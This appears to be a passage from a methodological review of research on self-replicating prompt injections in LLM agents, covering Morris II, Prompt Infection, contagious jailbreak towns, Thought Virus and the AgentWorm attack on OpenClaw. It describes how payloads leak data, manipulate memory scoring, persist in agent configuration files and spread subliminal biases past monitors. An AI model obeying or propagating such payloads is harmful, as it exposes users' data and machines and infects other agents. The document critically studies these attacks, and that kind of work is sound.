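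Cohen and colleagues acknowledge this. They write that an attacker could make the instructions invisible, but the leaked information would still show. In a companion paper with much the same experiments, *Unleashing Worms and Extracting Data* (2024), they argue that relying on users is a poor substitute for fixing a flaw, and that no one would be checking in a fully automatic system. This is a good argument for fixing the flaw, but the rate is still missing.

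Cohen and colleagues also assumed that the next assistant would store the email, though this assumption was better supported. They cite work by the security firm Zenity showing that Microsoft's Copilot indexes incoming mail automatically. There is also evidence of retrieval in commercial products. In December 2025, Ticong reported in *GeminiJack Zero-Click Flaw Exposed Millions of Users in Google Workspace AI* that hidden instructions in a shared document, email or calendar invitation could steer Google's Gemini Enterprise and leak company data. That attack didn't copy itself, so it is evidence for the early steps in the chain but not for replication or delivery.

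### Twenty hops with retrieval guaranteed

One experiment did pass text from assistant to assistant. Cohen and colleagues put the 20 employees in random order and had the first employee's assistant write an email with the worm in its context. They gave the output to the second assistant as a received email, passed its output to the third, and so on for 20 hops. They ran 50 such chains.

At every hop, the researchers placed the worm in the context themselves and filled the remaining places with emails from the employee's store, so the chains tested only replication, not retrieval. The chains also used the subject-line method, which had the lowest retrieval rate of the three, so the experiment assumed retrieval where it was least likely.

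The worm's instructions and the leak both survived in more than 90% of chains up to the 11th hop at every context size. By the 20th hop, the rate had fallen to between 40% and 80%, depending on the size. Cohen and colleagues attribute the decline to randomness in the model's output. But if chance broke the same fraction of chains at every hop, a survival rate of 90% after 11 hops would fall to about 83% after 20, which is close to the 80% result but far above the 40% one. In the worst settings, something that built up along the chain, such as clutter around the copied text, probably made later copies harder to reproduce.

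They repeated the chains with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, with ten emails in the context. The share of chains in which the prompt was still replicating stayed near 100% throughout for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For Gemini 1.5 Pro it fell to 64% (32 of 50 chains) by the 20th hop, which is still a replication rate of about 98% per hop.

All the assistants in a chain ran the same model, so the experiment did not test whether the prompt could spread from one model to another. It seems likely that it could, because the score requires a word-for-word copy, so a Claude assistant would send out the same text that worked on Gemini. This is an advantage over Agent Smith's picture, which needed tuning for each model. The surrounding email would still differ, but a chain of mixed models would be easy to test.

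The worm also changes as it spreads, and the chain tests don't show how this affects retrieval. The model copies the instructions but not the opening paragraph about Enron, which helped the search find the worm. From the second carrier onwards, the worm follows an ordinary business email on some other subject, which may make it easier or harder to find. The retrieval rates all come from the original email, and the chains skipped retrieval, so the figure of one in five applies only to the first hop.

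### The missing placebo email

Only an exact copy of the worm's long, peculiar instructions counts as replication, so the baseline rate, at which assistants produce the text without having received it, is practically zero, as it was for Agent Smith's harmful sentence. A copy in an output therefore comes from the worm in the assistant's context, and shared susceptibility alone cannot explain it.

The leak is much less distinctive. It counts as a success if the draft contains one private item from the context, and an ordinary draft may well include a colleague's phone number or email address from an earlier message. Without a baseline from uninfected drafts, the leak rate is weak evidence of the worm's effect. Some of the leaked information was also false. In a separate test of a version that collected only email addresses, 26% of the addresses were wrong when the context held 10 emails, and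 37% when it held 100. A common error was constructing an address from a person's name.

Cohen and colleagues did generate replies without the worm, to train a detector they call the Virtual Donkey. They had the assistant answer 5,000 received emails from 100 Enron employees with ten ordinary emails in the context, then repeated the runs with the worm in place of one of the ten. Each pair of runs shares the employee, the received email and most of the context, so this is close to the comparison with and without the worm that the main experiment lacks. But they used the pairs to measure how much each output overlapped with the emails in its context, and did not report how often the replies without the worm leaked something.

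The overlap scores do give a baseline for copying in general. At its default setting, the detector caught every worm in the Enron test mail and raised a false alarm on 2.8% of ordinary replies. On emails from Hillary Clinton's time as US secretary of state, the false alarm rate was 12.3%. So ordinary copying varies a good deal between mailboxes, which would matter for any study that counted near matches as infections.

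A proper control for the worm would be an email that opens with the same Enron paragraph and continues with equally long, harmless instructions, with no request for a copy or a list. An ordinary email lacks the worm's length and form. The control's replication rate would almost certainly be zero, which would be uninformative, but its leak rate would show how much private information gets into drafts when the context contains a long, odd email. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), a study of malicious instructions stored in agents' memories, included a simpler baseline, the same email-drafting task with no malicious document in the store. Its searches usually returned everything in a store of three documents, so the design largely guaranteed exposure, as the 20-hop chains did.

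### Feasibility and the size of the effect

Cohen and colleagues asked whether attackers can build malware that exploits the language model inside an application and attacks a whole network of such applications. One working example is enough to answer yes, and a placebo would add little. Security Boulevard's *Self-Replicating AI Malware is Here* (2024) quotes their aim of acting as a "whistleblower" about the possibility of such worms. The researchers also had an ethical reason to leave the chain incomplete, since a test on live email services might have released the worm. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) likewise describes the work as a demonstration of feasibility, not a sighting of a worm on public email.

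There is good evidence that a model can read the text in an old email, reproduce it exactly in a new one, and do so again when the copy comes back as input. *Responsible Development of Offensive AI* (2025) reports that the attack also works on Falcon3, an open model released in December 2024.

The rates, however, are specific to the models and mailboxes tested. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and the providers' defences have changed since. Google, for instance, says it catalogues new attacks on its Workspace products, generates variants of them and retrains its defences on the results.

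In the published version of the paper, *Here Comes the AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2025) rename the worm RAGworm and claim that it spreads much faster. According to the abstract, each infected client infects 20 new clients within one to three days. At the earlier rate of one in five, infecting 20 clients would take 100 generated messages, all sent, stored and addressed to assistants that did not yet carry the worm. An infected user would have to write 33 to 100 such messages a day, so the claim holds only if users send a great deal of mail or the transmission rate is well above one in five.

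## Prompt Infection: malicious instructions in agent pipelines and a simulated town

In the Morris II chains, the researchers placed the worm in each assistant's context themselves. In a pipeline this happens automatically, because each agent does one part of a job and its output becomes part of the next agent's prompt. In *Prompt Infection*, Lee and Tiwari (2024) fed malicious instructions into such pipelines and measured how often the attack succeeded. They also released a payload in a simulated town whose agents talk in random pairs.

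Their agents ran OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-3.5, so the results describe models in use in October 2024. Lee, Tiwari and Miranda (2025) later published a ten-page version under the same title in a workshop proceedings.

### Global and local messaging

For the pipeline experiment, Lee and Tiwari paired each of 120 user instructions with three attacks, making 360 pairs. They ran the pipelines with global messaging, where every agent sees the whole message history, and with local messaging, where an agent sees only what earlier agents pass on to it.

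Suppose the first of four agents in a pipeline reads a poisoned document. Under global messaging, the fourth agent can find the original payload in the shared history and may obey it even if the second and third agents ignored it. That would be common exposure, with the history as the source. The fourth agent may also be reacting to a copy that the third agent wrote, which would be transmission. The success rate under global messaging includes both effects.

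Local messaging removes the shared history, so the payload reaches the fourth agent only if the others pass it on. Success was about 20% lower than with a shared history, so agents did pass on the payload, with modest losses. With three handovers, for example, a 20% loss would result if each handover worked 93% of the time, since 0.93³ is about 0.80.

That is only a rough estimate of the handover rate, because local messaging also shortens the prompt. An agent with less other text to read may be more likely to follow the payload, which would hide some of the loss.

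### The payload that does not copy itself

The study's most informative control is a payload that does not replicate. Under global messaging, every agent can still read it in the shared history, so its success rate measures the effect of shared exposure alone.

The self-replicating payload did 13.92% better than this control with GPT-4o and 209% better with GPT-3.5. These must be relative differences, since a success rate can't rise by 209 percentage points. The non-replicating payload therefore achieved about 88% of the self-replicating one's success rate with GPT-4o (1/1.139) and about 32% with GPT-3.5 (1/3.09). With GPT-4o, most of the apparent spread through the pipeline would have happened even if no agent had copied the payload.

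If the 20% loss under local messaging also applies to GPT-4o, copying without a shared history achieved about 80% of the full effect, and a shared history without copying achieved about 88%. Either route alone produced most of the effect, so there is no single correct way to divide it between them, and it would be wrong to attribute only 12% of the GPT-4o result to transmission. Closing one route in a real system would therefore help very little, since an operator who stopped sharing the full history would still face about 80% of the effect.

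GPT-3.5 gained far more from replication, but the comparison doesn't show why. A self-replicating payload adds copies of itself to the history as the work proceeds, so later agents read it several times, with the last copy near the end of their prompt. A weaker model might need that repetition. An experimenter could test this by pasting the non-replicating payload into the history as many times as the self-replicating one would have copied itself. If success rose to the same level, repetition would explain the gain, regardless of who wrote the copies.

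The advantage of replication also depended on the attack. For data theft, the self-replicating payload did 8.48% worse than the control as the number of agents grew. This is probably because theft takes several steps, such as fetching the data and sending it out, that different agents must carry out in order. Agents can garble the instructions each time they copy them, whereas the non-replicating payload stays in the history exactly as the attacker wrote it.

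### Which model resisted better

Lee and Tiwari also asked whether the stronger model is safer, but they contradict themselves on which of the two models resists better. The percentages they cite, 66% against 54% and 9% against 20%, come from a chart of why attacks failed, so they seem to be shares of failed attacks, not of all attempts.

The difference can reverse the ranking. Suppose one model withstands 10 of 100 attacks and ignores the payload in 66% of those 10, while another withstands 50 and ignores the payload in 54% of those 50. The first has ignored about 7 attacks and the second 27, despite its lower percentage. These totals are invented, but the published percentages alone cannot show which model ignores more attacks.

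### Ten agents and twenty agents

The town had between 10 and 50 agents, all running GPT-4o, which talked in random pairs. Lee and Tiwari put the payload in one agent's system prompt, the standing instructions an agent receives with every request, so that agent could not forget it. This made the start reliable, but it means the simulation tests how the payload spreads, not how it would first enter the town.

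On average, the infection reached the whole town by turn 4.7 with 10 agents and by turn 6.3 with 20. If each agent has one partner per turn, the seed agent alone would need at least 9 turns to reach everyone in the smaller town, and about 25 on average, because it would often meet the same agents again. The speed of the outbreak therefore shows that other agents must have passed the payload on, even without a non-replicating control for comparison.

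If every turn paired off the whole town at random and a carrier always infected its partner, we calculate that full infection would take an average of 4.7 turns for 10 agents and 6.1 for 20. Lee and Tiwari's figures are almost the same, so we can infer from the timing that GPT-4o agents nearly always took up the payload and passed it on. Otherwise, the timing reflects how the agents were paired, as it did with Agent Smith's picture.

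Lee and Tiwari conclude that the infection spreads more efficiently in larger towns. The larger town did gain infected agents faster, adding 19 in 6.3 turns (3.0 per turn), while the smaller one added 9 in 4.7 turns (1.9 per turn). But the infallible payload just described shows a similar rise, from 1.9 to 3.1 per turn, even though it is equally infectious in both towns.

The rise follows whenever spreading time grows more slowly than population. If *T*(*N*) is the number of turns needed to infect a town of *N* agents, the average gain is (*N* − 1)/*T*(*N*) agents per turn. Early in an outbreak the number of carriers roughly doubles each turn, so doubling the town's size adds only one or two turns, and the average gain goes up. For 50 agents, the infallible payload would need about 8 turns. For a defender, greater efficiency would mean a higher chance of infection per meeting, and these timings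 are not evidence of that.

Lee and Tiwari do not state how many times they ran each town. The 100 runs they mention apply only to the importance ratings that agents give their memories. The outbreak figures are presumably averages, since an outbreak measured in whole turns cannot finish at turn 4.7. Three runs per town could produce 4.7 and 6.3 (14/3 and 19/3), and so could ten. With so few runs, the gap between 6.1 and 6.3 could easily be due to chance, as could a good part of the difference between the two towns.

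### Memory importance scores

The agents in the town keep memories of their conversations, and a model scores each memory for importance. The score helps determine which memories later return to the agent's prompt. The successful payload manipulated its own score so that the memory system would keep retrieving it. When Lee and Tiwari omitted this manipulation, the infection died out.

Both simulations used GPT-4o, and the agents met in the same way. The simulations differed in whether an agent that had read the payload would read it again when it next talked to someone. The failed outbreak alone might have suggested that GPT-4o was immune, but the successful one shows that it was very susceptible to text that its memory kept returning. Spread in Agent Smith and Morris II was likewise limited by whether the album search or mail search retrieved the payload.

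Still, the ablation does not show that memory design alone was responsible. The design let untrusted text influence its own ranking, but the payload could raise its score only because the model doing the scoring could be persuaded by the text. If the score had depended on a message's sender or age instead, the same model might have been much harder to infect. Lee and Tiwari's set-up would be a good place to test this.

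In more recent models, a malicious entry can stay in memory even when the agent rarely acts on it. *Bad Memory* (2026) tested single agents with malicious entries planted in their memory files, running ten trials in each setting. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 carried out the attack in 18.3% of trials, but the planted entry persisted in 93.3%. For GPT-5.2 the figures were 22.5% and 23.3%. Opus would therefore rank as far more infected than GPT-5.2 if a study counted persisting entries, but slightly less infected if it counted attacks carried out. In one case, Opus recognised a planted rule about brands and refused to follow it, but left the user to delete it. The rule was still there in later sessions, so in a simulated town that agent would carry the infection without acting on it.

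### Towns with a baseline

*A Troublemaker with Contagious Jailbreak Makes Chaos in Honest Towns* (Men, Cao and colleagues, 2024), published in the same month, describes a similar simulation and includes a control run with no attacker, which such simulations often lack. The agents ran Llama3-8B, a small open model, and each had its own memory. They asked one another questions about local life, such as which food truck makes the famous tacos, and stored the answers. A single attacker agent gave wrong answers. After the conversations, every agent took a multiple-choice test, and Men and colleagues counted the share of answers that matched the attacker's version.

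An agent that knows nothing will sometimes guess the attacker's answer, so the baseline rate is well above zero. The figures below are the highest shares reached during 150 rounds, averaged over towns in which almost none, half or almost all of the agents knew the right answers at the start.

| Town | No attacker | Non-replicating payload | Replicating payload |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 agents, anyone can meet | 14.7% | 97.3% | 100% |
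| 20 agents, anyone can meet | 16.8% | 69.5% | 90.5% |
| 100 agents, anyone can meet | 13.2% | 32.3% | 85.2% |
| 20 agents in a line | 13.3% | 20.7% | 44.2% |
| 20 agents in a star | 14.4% | 20.0% | 38.9% |

In the line, about a fifth of the answers were wrong with the non-replicating payload, but 13.3% were wrong in the same way with no attacker present, so the payload added only about 7 percentage points. An attacker in a line has at most two neighbours, and two of 19 agents is about 11%, so the attacker seems to have misled only its neighbours.

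A similar calculation explains why the non-replicating payload weakens as the town grows. Each agent asks questions in 75 of the 150 rounds, choosing a random partner and one of five topics. The chance that it ever asks the attacker a given question is about 95% in a town of 6, 55% in a town of 20 and 14% in a town of 100. Allowing for some guessing brings these figures fairly close to the observed 97%, 69% and 32%. The small excess in the larger towns may come from a little onward spread. But the attacker mostly reached its victims directly, so the result in the six-agent town could be mistaken for an epidemic even though there was hardly any contagion.

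The replicating payload held up much better, at 85.2% in the town of 100, and direct contact cannot explain the difference. Men and colleagues attribute it to what they call toxicity disappearing. The ordinary payload has a specially tuned ending that makes the memory search return it. When an agent repeats the claim in its own words, the ending is lost, and by the third retelling the search no longer favours the claim. The wrong answer also becomes less persuasive with retelling, but more slowly. The replicating version adds text that makes the model repeat the whole message, including the tuned ending. As in Lee and Tiwari's town, the outbreak depended on whether memory kept returning the payload.

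Men and colleagues report improvements of 23.51%, 18.95% and 52.93% for the line, the star and the town of 100. These are gaps in percentage points, whereas Lee and Tiwari report relative differences. As a relative difference, the town's improvement would be 164%.

Each setting also seems to have had only one run. A town of 20 agents has 19 potential victims answering five questions each, for a total of 95 answers, and every rate in the detailed results for these towns is a multiple of 1/95. The best result, 98.94%, is 94 out of 95. The results for 100 agents are likewise multiples of 1/495. The large gaps in the table are hard to attribute to chance, but the smaller ones, such as the gap between the line and the star, could easily change in another run.

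### Newer models

The models in both towns are now old, and there is some evidence that newer models are harder to fool. OpenAI writes that early models often followed instructions planted in a web page without questioning them, and that attackers have turned to social engineering as models have become less vulnerable. Willison (2026) describes a test in which 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running Opus 4.6, which had explicit instructions not to reveal credentials or run code in response to an email. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that Sonnet and stronger Claude models tend to treat self-propagating instructions as harmful even without a warning. Adding a warning to the prompts of more susceptible agents also made the payloads die out.

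None of this amounts to immunity. OpenAI says it trains an automated attacker, GPT-Red, by rewarding it for successful prompt injections and rewarding the defending models for resisting them. In September 2026 the company disclosed that such attackers had found payloads that copy themselves into emails, files and Slack messages. According to CBINEWS's *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), the attacks worked on a model based on GPT-5.4-mini and, in the Slack attack, on GPT-5.5. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI saw no effect outside simulated tool calls. These are examples of successful attacks, so they don't provide a rate to compare with Lee and Tiwari's.

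*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) does measure rates, in a design that resembles local messaging. Personal assistants with private memories work for different users and never talk to one another. Their users exchange reports and other files, and a payload in one file may enter an assistant's memory and reappear in the next file it writes. An agent infected directly by the planted file counts towards hop 1, and only an agent infected by another agent's file counts towards hop 2. The scoring therefore separates exposure to the planted file from transmission between agents.

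The study ran 36 simulated workplaces and households twice for each of four models. All the assistants in a run used the same model.

| Model | Agents that took up the attacker's goal | Runs reaching hop 2 | Runs reaching hop 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 47% | 67% | 44% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85% | 92% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 98% | 93% | 76% |

The study also separates the risk of encountering the payload from the risk of adopting its goal. Clean agents encountered the payload 18% to 55% of the time when they opened a file, depending on the model. After encountering it, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agents always adopted the goal, while agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, the most resistant model, did so 69% of the time. Luna's outbreaks were smaller partly because its agents wrote the payload into new files less often.

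The attack relied on more outside help than the one in *Prompt Infection*. Infected assistants sent their files to an outside service run by the attacker, which put a clean copy of the payload into each one. This avoids the decay that Men and colleagues observed, but the agents and the attacker share the work of replication. The assistant still had to remember the goal, write it into a draft and call the service, so the hops count as transmission. They are weaker evidence of how long a payload would last if agents alone copied it. In the variant without the service, the payload degraded with every hop.

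The researchers also tuned the payload for each model. An automated search took 4,002 trial jobs to find a payload that worked on GPT-5.6 Luna. They stopped a search against Grok 4.6 after 571 jobs because of the cost, when about a fifth of outbreaks were reaching hop 2. The rate for Luna had been about the same at a similar stage. A newer model that withstands a payload written for GPT-4o has therefore passed a fairly easy test, and Lee and Tiwari's rates don't measure how it would fare against a payload tuned for it.

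## Thought Virus: a bias passed on without visible instructions

Morris II and the payloads in Lee and Tiwari's pipelines contained explicit harmful instructions, so a person reading the messages could have spotted them. In *Thought Virus*, Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026) tested a three-digit number as the payload, which gives a reader no clue to its intended effect. When they instructed a model to love a certain number, it became more likely to name the lion as its favourite animal, although they had not mentioned animals.

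The agents pass the number on openly. The experimenters ask the seed agent to get everyone talking about it, and each agent writes an instruction for the next. Only the link between the number and the target animal is hidden. An agent with the number in its messages is therefore a carrier, and the symptom is naming the target animal more often than usual. The study has no rule for calling a single agent infected, because an agent may name the target animal, such as the lion, without being influenced by the number.

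### Where the idea comes from

Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025. As Feng, Springer and colleagues explain in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026), the experimenters tell one model, the teacher, to love owls and have it continue lists of numbers. They discard any reply that contains anything other than numbers and train a second model, the student, on the rest. The student often comes to prefer owls too. Cloud and colleagues found that this largely requires the teacher and student to share a base model, the trained network each starts from.

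Subliminal learning changes the student model's weights through training on thousands of examples. Thought Virus instead relies on subliminal prompting, which Zur and colleagues reported later the same year. This method requires no training, and the number appears only in the prompt. An agent should therefore lose the bias once the number drops out of its context, much as an Agent Smith carrier recovers when the picture leaves its album.

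### Six agents in a line

Weckbecker and colleagues linked six agents in a chain. The seed agent wrote an answer and a short command for the second agent, the second did the same for the third, and so on. In another arrangement, the last agent's answer also went back up the chain. Only the seed agent had the number in its system prompt. All six agents ran Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from 2024, and the researchers repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B in all six.

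For each of ten animals, the researchers first tried all 1,000 numbers from 000 to 999 on a single agent and kept the ten that biased it most towards that animal. They then ran 20 conversations for each number. After each conversation, they showed each agent the messages it had sent or received, asked for its favourite animal 200 times, and counted the replies that named the target. They also recorded the model's probability of giving the animal's name as the next word in a sentence about its favourite. For Llama they report only these probabilities, because some of the animals came up too rarely to show in 200 replies.

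Thought Virus compares the results with the baseline rate, from an agent that had not taken part in any conversation, and with the rate from the same chain with ten numbers picked at random.

### Telling 12% from 8%

One agent naming the lion is not evidence of transmission, whereas an exact copy of the Morris II instructions is good evidence by itself. Contagion of a bias can only be detected by comparing how often agents name the lion with and without exposure to the bias, and detecting a small difference takes a lot of data.

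Suppose, using invented figures, that 12% of agents exposed to the number name the lion, compared with 8% of unexposed agents. With 100 conversations in each group and one question after each, we would expect 12 lions from the exposed agents and 8 from the unexposed ones. The standard error of the difference is √[(0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92)/100], or 4.2 percentage points, which is larger than the difference itself. In about one such experiment in five, the unexposed agents would name the lion at least as often as the exposed ones.

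To have an 80% chance of detecting the gap at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.12 × 0.88 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.04² ≈ 880 conversations

or 1,760 in all. If the next hop halves the gap, to 10% against 8%, the requirement rises to about 3,200 per group. A bias that fades along a chain therefore becomes hard to detect well before it disappears.

Asking one agent 200 questions gives less information than running 200 conversations, because all the replies follow from the same messages. If replies after the same conversation had a correlation of only 0.05, 200 of them would be equivalent to about 18 independent replies. Twenty conversations would yield 4,000 replies, equivalent to about 365 independent ones, well short of the 880. Pooling ten numbers, as Weckbecker and colleagues do for their averages, would bring the total to about 3,650.

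The four-point gap is also a net figure, equal to the share of agents that the message turned towards the lion minus the share it turned away. Nobody can tell which of the 12 lion answers the message caused.

The unexposed rate has to come from the same experiment, because it can differ between laboratories. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) repeated an experiment by Cloud and colleagues on Qwen2.5-7B. The reproduction confirmed the general finding, but the baseline preference for dragons was higher than in the original.

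### The bias at each hop

The table shows how often agents named the target animal after conversations about the ten selected numbers, divided by how often they did so after conversations about random numbers. A value of 1 means no difference. We calculated the medians in the last row from the ratios Weckbecker and colleagues report for all ten animals in the one-way chain.

| Target animal | Seed agent | Hop 1 | Hop 2 | Hop 3 | Hop 4 | Hop 5 |
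|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee | 217.3 | 6.7 | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| Lion | 20.2 | 6.3 | 5.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Kangaroo | 5.6 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 1.8 |
| Penguin | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| Elephant | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Median of ten animals | 5.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

For the seed agent and the first two hops, the difference was statistically significant in 29 of the 30 combinations of animal and agent. It was significant for six animals at hop 3, five at hop 4 and three at hop 5. If the ten tests at hop 5 were independent, three or more significant results would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so some of the bias probably reached the end of the chain. The results for the other seven animals are consistent with either a small effect or none. The two-way chain gave similar results.

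Weckbecker and colleagues highlight larger figures, including a 437-fold increase over the baseline rate at hop 5. Most of that increase did not come from the selected number. At hop 5, no selected number produced a rate more than 7.2 times the average for random numbers, so for the animal with the 437-fold increase, conversations about random numbers must have raised the rate at least 60-fold by themselves (437/7.2). After six models talk enthusiastically about any number, they seem to name unusual favourite animals more often.

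Even the ratio of 7.2 overstates the payload's effect, because it compares the best of ten selected numbers with the average of ten random ones. The best of ten will exceed an average even if no number has any special effect. If rates varied from number to number with a standard deviation of half their mean, the best of ten would be about 1.8 times the average by luck. The fairer ratio for the same animal, the kangaroo, is the 1.8 in the table.

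The bias could fade because fewer agents pass the number on, or because later agents mention it with less enthusiasm. Weckbecker and colleagues write that agents occasionally failed to mention it. Counting the messages that contain the number at each hop would show how much of the decline comes from agents not passing it on.

### The placebo and the leaks

Neither comparison uses a chain that begins with an unbiased agent. The random-number chains are a better control for this purpose because their first agent favours its number just as strongly and their messages have the same form, which makes them close to a placebo. A chain with an unbiased first agent would probably have discussed something else, and the 60-fold rise shows how misleading a comparison with it could be. That comparison would still interest an operator who wants to know how far such a conversation shifts agents from their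 normal behaviour, whatever the reason.

Even a random number may nudge a model towards some animal. Averaging over ten random numbers gives the effect of a typical one, and the table shows how much stronger the effect of the selected numbers is.

Common exposure is easy to rule out in the one-way chain because the agent at hop 2 receives only the order that the agent at hop 1 wrote, and nothing from the seed agent. The orders make the spread less stealthy than the name suggests. Weckbecker and colleagues argue that the attack would get past monitors that look for harmful content, but a monitor could notice agents urging one another to praise a number.

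A more serious worry is that the agents named the animal in their messages, since an agent that reads "lion" may simply repeat it. Weckbecker and colleagues searched the messages for the animal's name and discarded the conversations that contained it, fewer than 1% of the total. This probably makes the effect look slightly smaller, because an agent that volunteers the name is likely to have picked up the bias.

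However, a search for one word would miss a mention of manes or savannahs. A related experiment suggests that such hints can matter. Other researchers had a teacher with a preference for Catholicism answer everyday questions, then filtered out the answers that gave the preference away. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 of the remaining answers. When they had a different model filter newly generated answers, students named Catholicism about half as often in one setting, though they trained only one student for this comparison. Messages about a favourite number leave less room for hints than answers to everyday questions do, but searching for related words would be easy.

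### False answers

To test an effect more relevant to safety, Weckbecker and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Their version has 684 questions with four possible answers each. They picked the ten numbers that made a single Qwen agent most accurate and the ten that made it least accurate, and passed each down a chain of three agents.

| | "Deceitful" numbers | "Truthful" numbers | Gap |
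|---|---|---|---|
| Seed agent | 70.8% | 71.8% | 1.0 |
| Hop 1 | 73.2% | 73.8% | 0.6 |
| Hop 2 | 73.8% | 74.2% | 0.4 |

All three gaps are statistically significant, but the last amounts to about three questions out of 684. An agent with a neutral prompt and no conversation scored 78.7%, so the conversation lowered the score at hop 2 by more than four points, whichever kind of number it was about. Even without a conversation, the agent answered about a fifth of the questions wrongly, so many false answers were not caused by another agent.

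This experiment also lacks the random-number comparison that made the animal results interpretable, so the gap could mean either that the deceitful numbers lowered accuracy or that the truthful ones protected it. And because the researchers chose the numbers by their scores on TruthfulQA, the numbers may affect answers to those particular questions more than honesty in general. Testing them on a second set of questions would settle that. The version of *Thought Virus* listed by the machine-learning conference ICML drops "viral misalignment" from its subtitle and refers to "spreading subliminal biases", which fits the evidence better.

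### Does the receiver need the same model?

Weckbecker and colleagues report no chain of agents running different models. The method also worked on a second model, Llama, but in those tests the seed agent and all the receivers ran Llama. The researchers expect the link between a number and an animal to be specific to each model, so in a mixed group several models might take up the number while only one connects it with the lion.

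Research on subliminal learning suggests the same, although it concerns training and may not carry over to prompts. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number sequences, written by a Qwen teacher with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student did so in a few percent, compared with none of 1,000 answers before training. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested the transfer of skill at counting letters. A student from a different model family showed no measurable gain, scoring 9.5% compared with 9.3% for a control student whose teacher had no special skill.

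Tang, Anand and Paulo, in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), tested whether teacher and student need a shared base model more systematically, by varying the models' starting weights, training data, size and architecture. Some transfer occurred despite every change, so a shared base model is not necessary, but it helps a great deal. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97% of students favoured the target animal more than any control student did, and the median increase among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, which has a different architecture, 14% of students exceeded every control, with a median increase of 2.5 points.

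A possible reason comes from Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026). They find that an instruction to love cats acts much like a constant push on the model's internal activity in one direction. The push makes the model talk about cats and, as a side effect, changes which numbers it writes. Training on those numbers teaches a copy of the model the same push. In another model, the direction that stands for cats has different side effects, so the numbers don't match them. Applying OLMo's own push for a trait made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written with that trait.

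The animal results in Thought Virus would still be evidence of transmission even if future tests found that the bias passes only between agents with the same model. Agents in the selected-number and random-number chains run the same model, so shared susceptibility cannot explain the difference between the chains. The difference comes from the number in the messages, and beyond the first hop those messages come from agents whose own system prompts never mentioned that number. Sharing a model would then be a condition for the spread, just as a virus can infect only cells with the right receptor.

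A team that mixes models would not necessarily be safe in that case. Because the number spreads by open request, an agent running a different model could be unaffected by it and still pass it to a Qwen agent that responds to it, as might happen with Agent Smith's picture.

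## AgentWorm: a message-borne worm on the OpenClaw agent framework

Most of the outbreaks described so far took place in software that the experimenters had written themselves. In March 2026, Zhang and colleagues described a worm for OpenClaw, an open-source framework for running personal agents. By their count, it had more than 40,000 active installations. An OpenClaw agent can run commands on its owner's computer, read web pages, install add-ons called skills, and exchange messages on services such as Telegram and Discord. The first version of the study called the worm ClawWorm and tested four models. The current version calls it AgentWorm and adds a fifth model and a second framework, Hermes Agent.

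The worm stayed on a closed testbed. Several OpenClaw agents ran on one computer without sharing files or conversation history, and a relay replaced the messaging services. The agents could therefore reach each other only by sending messages.

### Infection that outlasts the conversation

A payload on OpenClaw can last longer than Agent Smith's picture and, unlike a Morris II email, does not depend on a search to return it. Each agent has plain-text configuration files of standing instructions, which the framework adds to the prompt at the start of every session. If a payload gets into one of these files, it will be in the next session's prompt even if the user erases the conversation that brought it in. The agent stays infected until someone repairs the file.

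To test this, Zhang and colleagues restarted infected agents five times in each of 90 trials. In all 90 trials, the payload was still in the configuration at the fifth restart. The agents carried out its harmful action after 78% to 90% of restarts, depending on how the infection had arrived. That would make γ, the chance of recovery in the Agent Smith equation, zero.

The restart trials seem to have used only Minimax-M2.5, the study's default model and the one most susceptible to the worm. Other models might remove the payload. In the *Bad Memory* tests, for example, planted entries survived far more often with Opus 4.7 than with GPT-5.2, although those entries were in memory files.

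### What counted as infection

The study checked each target agent in three ways:

- Persistence: the agent's configuration contained keywords from the payload.
- Execution: after a restart, the harmful action left a distinctive file on the computer.
- Propagation: the agent's answer to an ordinary request in a new channel included the payload.

A trial succeeded only if the agent met all three conditions. This definition of infection is stricter than carriage or symptoms alone, and it misses some agents that can spread the worm. With Kimi-K2.5, 55% of agents included the payload in their answers, but only 40% met every condition. If an agent needs the payload in its configuration to pass it on, the difference of 15 percentage points represents carriers that spread the worm without showing the symptom, more than a quarter of the infectious Kimi agents. Kimi often blocked the harmful command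 after a restart, which protected the owner's computer but did not protect the next agent.

### Models, routes and harms

Zhang and colleagues tested every combination of five models, three infection routes (a web page, a skill package and a direct message) and three harms (collecting information about the computer, wasting its resources and putting it under outside control). They call the harms payloads, but this report calls them symptoms. Across the 45 combinations, the worm succeeded in 63% of trials.

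The March version had 36 cells, because it covered only four models. Each cell had 50 trials, 1,800 in all, and the researchers reset the whole environment before each one. The overall success rate was 64.5%, with these rates by model and route:

| Model | Web page | Skill package | Direct message | All routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-M2.5 | 66% | 91% | 96% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 73% | 89% | 71% | 78% |
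| GLM-5 | 39% | 90% | 39% | 56% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 37% | 53% | 31% | 40% |
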